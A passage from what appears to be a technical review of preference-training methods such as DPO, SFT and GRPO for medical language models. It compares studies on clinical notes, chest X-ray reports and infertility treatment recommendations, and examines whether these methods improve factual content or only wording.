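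DPO did correct other errors. For example, the untrained model wrote only that glucose was elevated, while the trained one gave the reading, 307 mg/dL, and the insulin dose. But the paper gives only one example of each type of error and doesn't count how often each occurred before and after training. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that omissions and distorted values remain and say that clinicians must check the output.

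The overlap scores can't settle the question either, because GPT's rewrites were both the preferred texts in training and the references for BLEU and BERTScore. Anything that made Mistral write more like GPT would have raised these scores. The obvious alternative to DPO is SFT on the same 7,070 rewrites, but Fan and colleagues don't report results for it. Their only SFT comparison used 500 examples, and they measured only perplexity, which was 15.2 for SFT and about 14 for DPO.

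It's also unclear how carefully anyone checked the preferred texts. The abstract calls the GPT outputs expert-verified, but the limitations section says no human experts validated the preference pairs.

The study therefore doesn't show whether the notes became more correct or mainly better presented, or whether DPO did more than SFT would have. To find out, researchers could train one model with SFT and another with DPO on the same rewrites, then count the wrong, missing and invented facts in each model's notes.

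### Pairs that differ in their facts

DPO is more likely to improve substance if the chosen and rejected texts differ mainly in their facts. Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried such pairs soon after DPO appeared, in *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization*. They used real discharge instructions as the chosen texts. To make the rejected texts, they had ChatGPT edit copies of the instructions to leave out essential details and add unnecessary ones, while keeping each copy plausible and about the same length.

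DPO produced consistent but small gains over SFT. For Llama 2 7B, ROUGE-1 rose from 31.9 to 33.3, and a factuality score from GPT-4 from 6.35 to 6.65. When medical students ranked summaries from four models for factuality (1 was best), the DPO version averaged 2.09 and the SFT version 2.24. With only 128 test cases, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The edits were meant to make the summaries factually worse, but the students judged that only about 39% did, mostly by leaving something out. Training on these pairs may therefore have taught the model more about omissions than about invented facts.

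In *UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a model's own mistakes instead. A doctor calls out brief findings during a scan, and the system expands them into a full report in Chinese. One cue mentions an enlarged gallbladder, then gallstones, then a size of 8.6 by 4.6. A doctor can tell from the numbers that this is the size of the gallbladder, but a model trained only with SFT might report it as the size of the stones.

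To find such mistakes, Hao and colleagues had the SFT model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, write reports for about 21,500 cues. An evaluator model then scored the reports for accuracy and completeness. Those that scored low on either became the rejected outputs, and the correct reports became the chosen ones. This produced 1,804 pairs for one round of DPO.

The next table compares versions with and without DPO on 1,311 real cases. "Templates" means the model also received the hospital's standard report for similar findings. GPT-4.1 scored accuracy, completeness and clarity out of five, and BLEU-4 is out of 100.

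| Training | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.56 | 4.70 | 4.90 | 86.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 4.74 | 4.83 | 4.97 | 87.9 |
| SFT with templates | 4.62 | 4.78 | 4.98 | 88.5 |
| SFT with templates, then DPO | 4.82 | 4.82 | 4.99 | 89.4 |

With templates, DPO raised accuracy by 0.20 and clarity by 0.01. Clarity was almost perfect before DPO, so SFT had already taught the model to write fluent reports. DPO removed about half of the remaining shortfall in accuracy. This is stronger evidence for DPO than the nursing study offers, because the models with and without DPO had the same SFT. But it still relies on a judge model, and there was no control with extra SFT on the 1,804 correct reports.

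Hao and colleagues also had five sonographers use the system in their daily work. Three specialists then compared 50 of its reports with the ones doctors had written for the same patients, without knowing which was which. They preferred the system's report in 12% of cases and the doctor's in 16%, and rated the other 72% as equal. The paper describes this as 84% of the system's reports being as good or better, though by the same count 88% of the doctors' reports were as good or better.

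This is a useful test of the whole system, but it doesn't show what DPO contributed, and nobody measured how long doctors took to correct the drafts. The doctors were busy and didn't always say everything aloud, so their own reports sometimes contained findings that the system had never received. This may explain some of the system's losses.

Pairs can also come from automatic error detection. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) has a model revise its summary after detectors flag likely errors, then uses the revised summary as the chosen output and the original as the rejected one. However, targeting one type of error may leave others untouched. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024), invented references to earlier scans became rarer, but experts did not find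 fewer major errors.

### Learning from clinicians' edits

AI scribes listen to a visit and draft the note, so hospitals that use them get a correction every time a clinician edits a draft. The draft and the edited version look like a ready-made preference pair. Clinicians would go on to edit the new model's drafts, which could provide pairs for the next round of training.

But clinicians often add information that wasn't in the model's input. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 visits for which a commercial scribe had drafted part of the note. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the input didn't support. A clinician might correctly add a recent lab result, for example, but a model trained on that edit can learn to make up lab results.

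Real edits aren't publicly available, so Jeong and colleagues tested this with simulated ones. Three small models drafted summaries of hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match the content and style of clinicians' summaries. Each model was then trained on its edited drafts with SFT rather than DPO. MEDCON measures how many medical concepts a summary shares with the clinician's version, and the accuracy score, from 1 to 5, measures how well the patient's earlier notes support the summary.

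| Model | MEDCON before | MEDCON after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229 | 0.359 | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.253 | 0.380 | 3.39 | 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 | 0.363 | 2.92 | 1.95 |

All three models wrote summaries that were more like the clinicians' and less faithful to the record. A study that measured only similarity to a reference text would have found a clear improvement and missed the loss of faithfulness.

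Undoing the unsupported edits before training prevented most of the damage and kept much of the gain. Nurse practitioners compared summaries from the trained and untrained models for ten hospital stays. The untrained model's summary was better supported in eight of them when the other model had been trained on all the edits. With the unsupported edits undone, the trained model's summary was at least as well supported in nine.

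GPT-5.5 also did the filtering. In one sample, it agreed with clinicians 78% of the time on whether an edit had support. It agreed with experts on only 13 of 25 edits when separating general improvements from personal preferences, such as bullet points instead of paragraphs. The experiment may also overstate the problem, because the database lacks some of the records that the clinicians had.

DPO could make unsupported edits more harmful. A draft and its edited version share most of their text, so the training signal comes mainly from what the clinician changed. If the clinician added a lab result from outside the record, DPO makes the model more likely to invent one. More rounds wouldn't average this out, because clinicians will know things that aren't in the record every time. If they notice invented results in the next round's drafts and delete them, the resulting pairs would train the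 model against inventing results.

LLaMA-Clinic largely avoided this problem. Its physicians corrected notes about conversations they hadn't taken part in, so they had the same information about the patient as the model. A hospital could do something similar by having a second clinician, who sees only the model's input, check the edits before they become training pairs. That would take more of the clinicians' time, which is what limited LLaMA-Clinic to two physician rounds.

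## Does it make medical reports and recommendations more correct?

Preference training can make medical text more correct, but it mostly improves the things that differ between the preferred and rejected texts in the training pairs, and other content can get worse. The evidence is firmer here than for clinical notes, because exam questions have answer keys and radiologists can check whether a scan shows fluid around the lungs. All the studies below ran a single stage of DPO, so they don't show what further rounds would add.

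### Four clinical tasks

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with SFT and then with DPO. Both stages used the same preferred answers, and DPO added a rejected answer to each. There were four tasks:

- **Infection:** decide whether a description meets a fixed rule for a urinary tract infection, which requires white blood cells in the urine as well as urinary symptoms.
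- **Exam questions:** name the diagnosis or treatment without seeing any options. The rejected answer was a random wrong option from the original multiple-choice question.
- **Summaries:** condense a discharge note into two or three sentences. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and Llama 2 the rejected ones.
- **Triage:** decide whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer a patient's message, and whether it is urgent. One physician labelled the messages.

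The table gives the share of correct answers for exam questions, GPT-4's grade out of five for summaries, and F1 for the rest. F1 combines the share of true cases the model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

| Task | Llama, untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Mistral, untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
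| Exam questions | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Summaries | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Triage: who answers | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Triage: urgency | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

(The paper's abstract gives 0.52 for Mistral's SFT score on who should answer, but its results section gives 0.58.)

DPO clearly helped both models with exam questions and with choosing who should answer. It helped only Llama with urgency, and helped neither model with infections. Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT teaches simple word associations, which are enough for tasks with a fixed rule, while DPO teaches more complex patterns by contrasting preferred answers with rejected ones. But the infection scores were already at 0.97 or above after SFT, so DPO had almost nothing left to improve. The explanation also doesn't account for Mistral's urgency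 score, which DPO didn't improve even though urgency has no fixed rule.

The rejected answer adds no information in triage because there are only two possible answers, so if "physician" is right, "medical assistant" must be wrong. DPO therefore got more from the same labels as SFT, which makes its gains harder to explain. SFT on 1,300 labelled messages had hardly improved Llama's choice of who should answer, so different SFT settings might have closed some of the gap. Longer training probably wouldn't have, because the researchers ran SFT until the validation error levelled off.

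The exam results are the best evidence in this study that DPO improved the substance of the answers. At least two physicians compared each answer with the key, and the first two agreed 97% of the time. Llama gained 8 percentage points, or about 33 more correct answers out of 410, which fluent wording can't easily explain. Both models still got most questions wrong.

The summary grades are much weaker evidence. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and then graded the results, so a higher grade may only mean that the model learned to write like GPT-4. Nobody counted the errors in the summaries. DPO took two to four times as much GPU time as SFT, which makes it a poor choice for a task like the infection rule.

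### Findings that the original reports leave out

Chest X-ray reports allow a closer comparison of wording and content, because software can extract their findings. CheXbert, for example, labels 14 findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs.

Radiologists don't always report everything a scan shows. If a doctor orders an X-ray to check the position of a tube, the radiologist may not mention a slightly enlarged heart. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues had two radiologists read scans from CheXpert, a public dataset. Among cases where at least one of them saw the condition, the original report omitted an enlarged heart in 14 of 32, partial lung collapse in 21 of 55, and fluid around the lungs in 16 of 142. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on such reports trains a model to reproduce these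 omissions.

The PU-DPO method builds pairs of reports that differ in a single finding. The model writes a report, and a separate language model edits it to agree with the radiologist's report on that finding. This second model then makes two versions, one that mentions the finding and one that leaves it out. If the radiologist reported the finding, the version that mentions it is better. If not, ordinary DPO treats the version without it as better, which may be wrong.

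Suppose 30 of 100 patients have fluid around the lungs but the reports mention it for only 20. Ordinary DPO trains the model to leave it out for the other 80, including ten patients who have it. PU-DPO corrects for this with the loss

$$\alpha\,\big(L^{+}_{\text{known}} - L^{-}_{\text{known}}\big) + L^{-}_{\text{all}}$$

where $L^+$ is the average DPO loss for preferring the version with the finding, $L^-$ is the average loss for preferring the version without it, and $\alpha$ is the share of patients who have the finding, here 0.3. The last term covers all 100 patients. Subtracting 0.3 times the average for the 20 known cases removes the contribution of all 30 patients with fluid, which leaves the 70 who really don't have it. This works only if the 20 reported cases are typical of the ten unreported ones, and if the developer has a good estimate of $\alpha$.

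Kobayashi and colleagues trained three public models with either SFT or PU-DPO. The PU-DPO runs seem to have started from the public models, not from the new SFT versions, so the table compares two ways of training the same model. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a report shares with the radiologist's. The other columns give F1 for the three findings that the pairs targeted, then for all 14.

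| Model and test data | ROUGE-L, SFT | ROUGE-L, PU-DPO | Three findings, SFT | Three findings, PU-DPO | 14 findings, SFT | 14 findings, PU-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad, CheXpert | 0.281 | 0.169 | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.747 | 0.695 |
| MedGemma, CheXpert | 0.267 | 0.149 | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.735 | 0.723 |
| NV-Reason, CheXpert | 0.243 | 0.078 | 0.759 | 0.818 | 0.714 | 0.720 |
| LLaVA-Rad, MIMIC-CXR | 0.284 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 0.821 | 0.634 | 0.716 |
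| MedGemma, MIMIC-CXR | 0.277 | 0.210 | 0.649 | 0.807 | 0.587 | 0.708 |
| NV-Reason, MIMIC-CXR | 0.281 | 0.087 | 0.683 | 0.752 | 0.616 | 0.666 |

SFT scored higher in every comparison of wording but lower in every comparison on the three target findings, where it left the models worse than before training. This is strong evidence that preference training improves more than a text's wording. With PU-DPO, LLaVA-Rad's ROUGE-L on MIMIC-CXR, another public dataset, hardly changed (0.237 before and 0.235 after), while its F1 on the three findings rose from 0.722 to 0.821.

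Ordinary DPO achieved most of that gain without the correction for omissions. Using the same edited pairs, it reached 0.789 for this model and improved the three-finding score in five of the six cases. The contrast between the two versions of a report seems to matter more than the new loss.

The improvement is narrower than "better reports" suggests. On CheXpert, two of the three SFT models were ahead on all 14 findings. SFT also led in all six cases on RadGraph, which compares the clinical terms in two reports and the relations between them. Part of that lead may come from using the same terms as the radiologist, but a report needs to cover more than three findings.

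PU-DPO also made the models more likely to report a finding. On MIMIC-CXR, the share of target findings that LLaVA-Rad detected rose from 67.8% to 82.5%, but its false alarm rate in cases without the finding also rose, from 6.5% to 11.2%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on who reads the report. A radiologist who checks every scan can easily delete a false alarm but may overlook a finding that the model missed.

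### Does the correction itself work?

To test the correction for omissions directly, Kobayashi and colleagues took scans with known findings and randomly deleted mentions of those findings. When they deleted 30% of the mentions of an enlarged heart, ordinary DPO's detection rate fell from 77% to 68%, while PU-DPO's fell only from 80% to 78%. These conditions were ideal for PU-DPO because the omissions were random and the researchers supplied the true value of $\alpha$.

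A related control tested whether training on the preferred reports alone would have been enough. The researchers measured how well each model's preference between the two versions of a report predicted whether the patient had fluid around the lungs. They used the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probability, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and 0.25 for always answering 50%. The untrained model scored 0.238, SFT on the preferred reports with the same correction scored 0.233, and PU-DPO scored 0.170. So the models learned mainly from the contrast with the rejected version.

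The results are less certain for real omissions. Five radiologists had labelled 500 CheXpert scans, which included 80 cases of partial lung collapse and 102 enlarged hearts that the original reports didn't mention. PU-DPO recovered more of the missing lung collapses than ordinary DPO did, but not more of the enlarged hearts. An image model also detected systematic differences between the reported and unreported enlarged hearts, which violates the method's main assumption. Kobayashi and colleagues say the sample is too small to establish a consistent improvement.

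### Correcting the facts but keeping the wording

Preference pairs for medical reports usually treat the radiologist's report as preferred and the model's as rejected. The two differ in word order, stock phrases and length as well as facts, so DPO can raise the probability of the preferred report by learning the radiologist's style. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the stylistic differences with a method called DPO-Clin, described in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*.

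Suppose a model writes "The heart is normal in size. There is a small left effusion", and the radiologist wrote "Cardiomegaly. No effusion." DPO-Clin would train the model to prefer something like "The heart is enlarged. There is no left effusion" over its own version. This preferred version states the radiologist's findings in the model's style. To produce it, software lists the clinical terms in both reports and marks each as correct, invented, missing, or wrongly affirmed or denied. GPT-4o then uses the list to rewrite the model's report.

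A second step makes the preference depend on the image. The researchers search the training data for a similar scan that the model's wrong report would describe correctly. For the original scan $x_1$ the corrected report $y_1$ is preferable, and for the other scan $x_2$ the model's report $y_2$ is. The loss adds up both preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_1;\,y_1\succ y_2) + \mathcal{L}(x_2;\,y_2\succ y_1)$$

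A model that ignored the images could not achieve a low total loss. If it favoured $y_1$ by a margin $m$ for one scan, it would do the same for the other, where the margin counts as $-m$. The total loss would then be $-\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m)$, which has a minimum of 1.386 at $m=0$. To get below that, the model has to change its preference when the scan changes.

DPO-Clin also covers findings that the model got right but was unsure about. It replaces such a finding with the model's next most likely guess and uses the altered report as the rejected one.

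This comparison started from SFT models, unlike the PU-DPO one, so it shows what the preference stage added. Hu and colleagues trained two systems on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on that dataset and on IU X-Ray, which neither had trained on. The last two columns give F1 for the 14 findings.

| System and test data | ROUGE-L, SFT | ROUGE-L, with DPO-Clin | Findings, SFT | Findings, with DPO-Clin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
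| R2GenGPT, MIMIC-CXR | 0.297 | 0.321 | 0.504 | 0.545 |
| RADAR, MIMIC-CXR | 0.397 | 0.419 | 0.627 | 0.654 |
| R2GenGPT, IU X-Ray | 0.270 | 0.292 | 0.446 | 0.492 |
| RADAR, IU X-Ray | 0.276 | 0.298 | 0.546 | 0.580 |

Wording and findings both improved, so it isn't clear from these scores alone which of them DPO mainly affected. In the ablations, when the researchers used the radiologist's original report as the preferred text instead of the rewritten one, BLEU rose slightly but the clinical scores fell. With the same method and scans, changing the preferred texts therefore shifted DPO's effect from content towards wording.

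A preference stage can make a model less accurate if the reports treated as correct contain mistakes. When GPT-4o corrected the reports without the list of clinical terms, the findings score for RADAR was 0.615, below the SFT model's 0.627. With the list, it was 0.645. Both results are without the step for uncertain findings.

Switching between images helped less than preferring corrected reports did. On R2GenGPT, ordinary DPO with the corrected reports raised the average F1 over the 14 findings from 0.389 to 0.420, and adding the second image raised it to 0.437. Hu and colleagues also report gains on endoscopy reports, but they used only automatic scores, with no ratings from clinicians.

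### References to scans that don't exist

Radiologists often compare a scan with an earlier one. A model trained on their reports learns to write "the opacity has increased" even when it has only one image. These comparisons are invented, and they can also replace useful information. For example, a doctor who reads "cardiac size is unchanged" can't tell whether the heart is enlarged.

*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* describes an attempt to remove this one fault. GPT-4 edited about 20,000 real reports line by line. It changed lines such as "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present" and deleted those that meant nothing without the earlier scan. Each edited report became the preferred output and its original the rejected one.

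Most lines in such a pair are identical, so the researchers also tried giving the shared lines half their normal weight in the loss, or none. They worried that ordinary DPO would penalise correct statements just because they appeared in a rejected report. That risk is probably smaller than it sounds, because text before the first difference has the same probability in both reports and cancels exactly. Later shared lines cancel only in part, because they follow different text.

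DPO reduced the number of lines that referred to earlier scans by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, while automatic measures of clinical accuracy stayed about the same. GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of these references from the preferred reports, but the pairs could still train the model to avoid them because the rejected reports contained more of them.

This is an improvement in substance, since the trained model makes fewer unfounded claims. The training didn't make the model better at reading scans, which isn't surprising, because the pairs never contrasted a right diagnosis with a wrong one.

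### Recommendations for infertility treatment

Treatment recommendations are harder to check than scans, because doctors can reasonably choose different plans. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) used 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu. A model with 8 billion parameters received each patient's history and test results, then had to explain its reasoning and fill in five fields: the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, the treatment, the protocol for stimulating the ovaries, and the starting dose of the hormone used to stimulate them.

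The researchers began with SFT and then tried three additions: DPO, GRPO, and treatment guidelines in the prompt. GRPO rewarded the model for matching the record on every field except the initial diagnosis. These are the results on 821 held-out cases:

| Field | SFT | Guidelines in prompt | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type | 92.6% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| Initial diagnosis (at least one match) | 87.5% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 89.4% |
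| Treatment | 73.8% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Stimulation protocol | 63.7% | 59.4% | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Average dose error (units) | 43.9 | 48.4 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

The methods performed fairly similarly on four of the fields. Even GRPO's 2.7-point lead over SFT on treatment was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. But DPO cut the success rate on the initial diagnosis by more than half, a harm that the results on the other four fields would not have revealed.

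Liu and colleagues describe this as instability and don't identify the cause. One possible cause is the training pairs, which seem to have paired the reference response for each case with the SFT model's own. In the 300 training cases that the model had already answered correctly, the two responses would have differed mostly in wording. The initial diagnosis is also the only one of the five fields written in long free text, so it has more wording for DPO to change. Alternatively, both responses in each pair may have become less likely during training, which the researchers could check from the probabilities.

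### Longer training on the same pairs

The researchers also tested whether the DPO training had been too short. They repeated it for two epochs, and then for up to ten with early stopping, which ends training when the loss on validation data stops improving.

| Field | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | Up to 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type | 92.2% | 72% | 53.6% |
| Treatment | 75.0% | 12% | 9.4% |
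| Stimulation protocol | 60.9% | 38% | 18% |
| Average dose error (units) | 45.1 | 55.5 | 58.5 |

These results come from epochs on fixed data, not new rounds, so they are evidence against reusing the same pairs but don't show what another round with fresh pairs would do. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, more training on old pairs made Zephyr much worse, while training on new outputs with good enough labels improved it.

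Treatment accuracy fell so far that, after two epochs, the model was right much less often than if it had always answered standard IVF, the recorded treatment in 59% of the test cases. It had therefore lost more than its ability to tell difficult cases apart. Perhaps it no longer filled in the treatment field properly, though the paper doesn't say so.

Such a fast collapse is also unusual. One epoch here was only about 190 updates at a low learning rate, and in Lin and colleagues' experiments extra epochs changed accuracy by about a point. A fault in the pairs or the training set-up may have contributed. Early stopping didn't prevent the collapse, possibly because DPO's loss can keep falling while the model's outputs get worse.

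### What two specialists preferred

Liu and colleagues then had two specialists in reproductive medicine, both co-authors of the paper, review 100 cases without knowing which model had written each response. The specialists compared SFT with GRPO, which had the better automatic scores overall. The review did not include DPO.

For each case, the specialists picked the best of three responses. They chose the SFT model's response 51.2% of the time, the GRPO model's 26.2%, and the plan from the patient's record 22.6%. The last figure doesn't reflect the work of human doctors alone, because GPT-4o drafted the reasoning that accompanied the recorded plan, and specialists then checked and edited it.

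The preference for SFT over GRPO is tentative. Between those two alone, one specialist preferred SFT in 77.5% of cases and the other in 54%. On separate five-point ratings, the SFT model scored about 0.1 higher for both reasoning and feasibility, but neither difference was significant after correction. The specialists gave the same rating only 41% of the time. Liu and colleagues describe the agreement as marginal and call the findings exploratory.

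They attribute this to GRPO's reward, which covered only the final fields and so did nothing to preserve good reasoning. That is plausible, but the specialists' ratings don't show that the SFT plans were more correct. SFT plans with exactly the recorded dose scored 4.23 for feasibility, and those with a different dose scored 4.19. The specialists may have accepted several doses as reasonable, or judged how coherent the plan sounded.

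The specialists also flagged unsupported or irrelevant statements in 18.5% of their reviews of SFT responses and 15% of their reviews of GRPO responses. Most of the 67 statements were harmless, like an invented breast cyst, but ten could have been unsafe if a doctor had acted on them. Neither model is ready for clinical use, as the paper acknowledges.

### What decides whether the content improves

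Across these studies, the results depend mainly on what differs between the two texts in a pair. Models got better at detecting a finding when the pairs differed in that finding, and stopped mentioning earlier scans when the pairs differed in those mentions. When the preferred text also came from a different writer than the rejected one, as in the ablation by Hu and colleagues, the model partly learned to imitate that writer. A developer can check for this before training by reading a few dozen pairs and asking what a model could learn from them without using the scan or the patient's record.

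The source of the labels matters because DPO cannot correct errors in them. When a radiologist checked 20 of PU-DPO's pairs in which the original report had mentioned the finding, only 14 of the preferred reports were clearly right. Most of the other six repeated an original report that sounded more certain than the scan justified. More training on such pairs would make a model overconfident in the same way.

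Automatic labels have their own faults. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a model write four reports for each chest X-ray, scored them against the radiologist's report, and used the best and worst as a preference pair. This needed no new work from radiologists and produced the best CheXbert scores on MIMIC-CXR at the time. But when they used the GREEN score to choose the pairs, one model's reports tended to get longer as their GREEN scores rose.

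The formula for GREEN shows how this can happen. A report with five matched findings and two errors scores 0.71. If the model adds four correct statements that something is normal, the score rises to 0.82, although both errors are still there. When a report is longer than the radiologist's, Hein and colleagues therefore divide its score by the ratio of the two lengths. If the padded report were one and a half times as long as the radiologist's, it would score 0.55.

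A length correction can't help when the radiologist's report is incomplete. If a model correctly mentions an enlarged heart that the radiologist left out, GREEN counts this as an error, and the more accurate report may be labelled the rejected one. Scoring reports against the scan, or against a second radiologist's reading, would avoid this.

The choice of score also determines whether anyone notices a change in content. In *LDP*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) added DPO to an SFT model that describes polyps in colonoscopy images. ROUGE-L, an overlap score, fell from 0.638 to 0.636, while physicians' ratings rose from 6.7 to 7.2 out of ten. But the ratings covered only four cases, and a fifth of each rating depended on correct terminology, so they don't show how much of the gain was medical accuracy.
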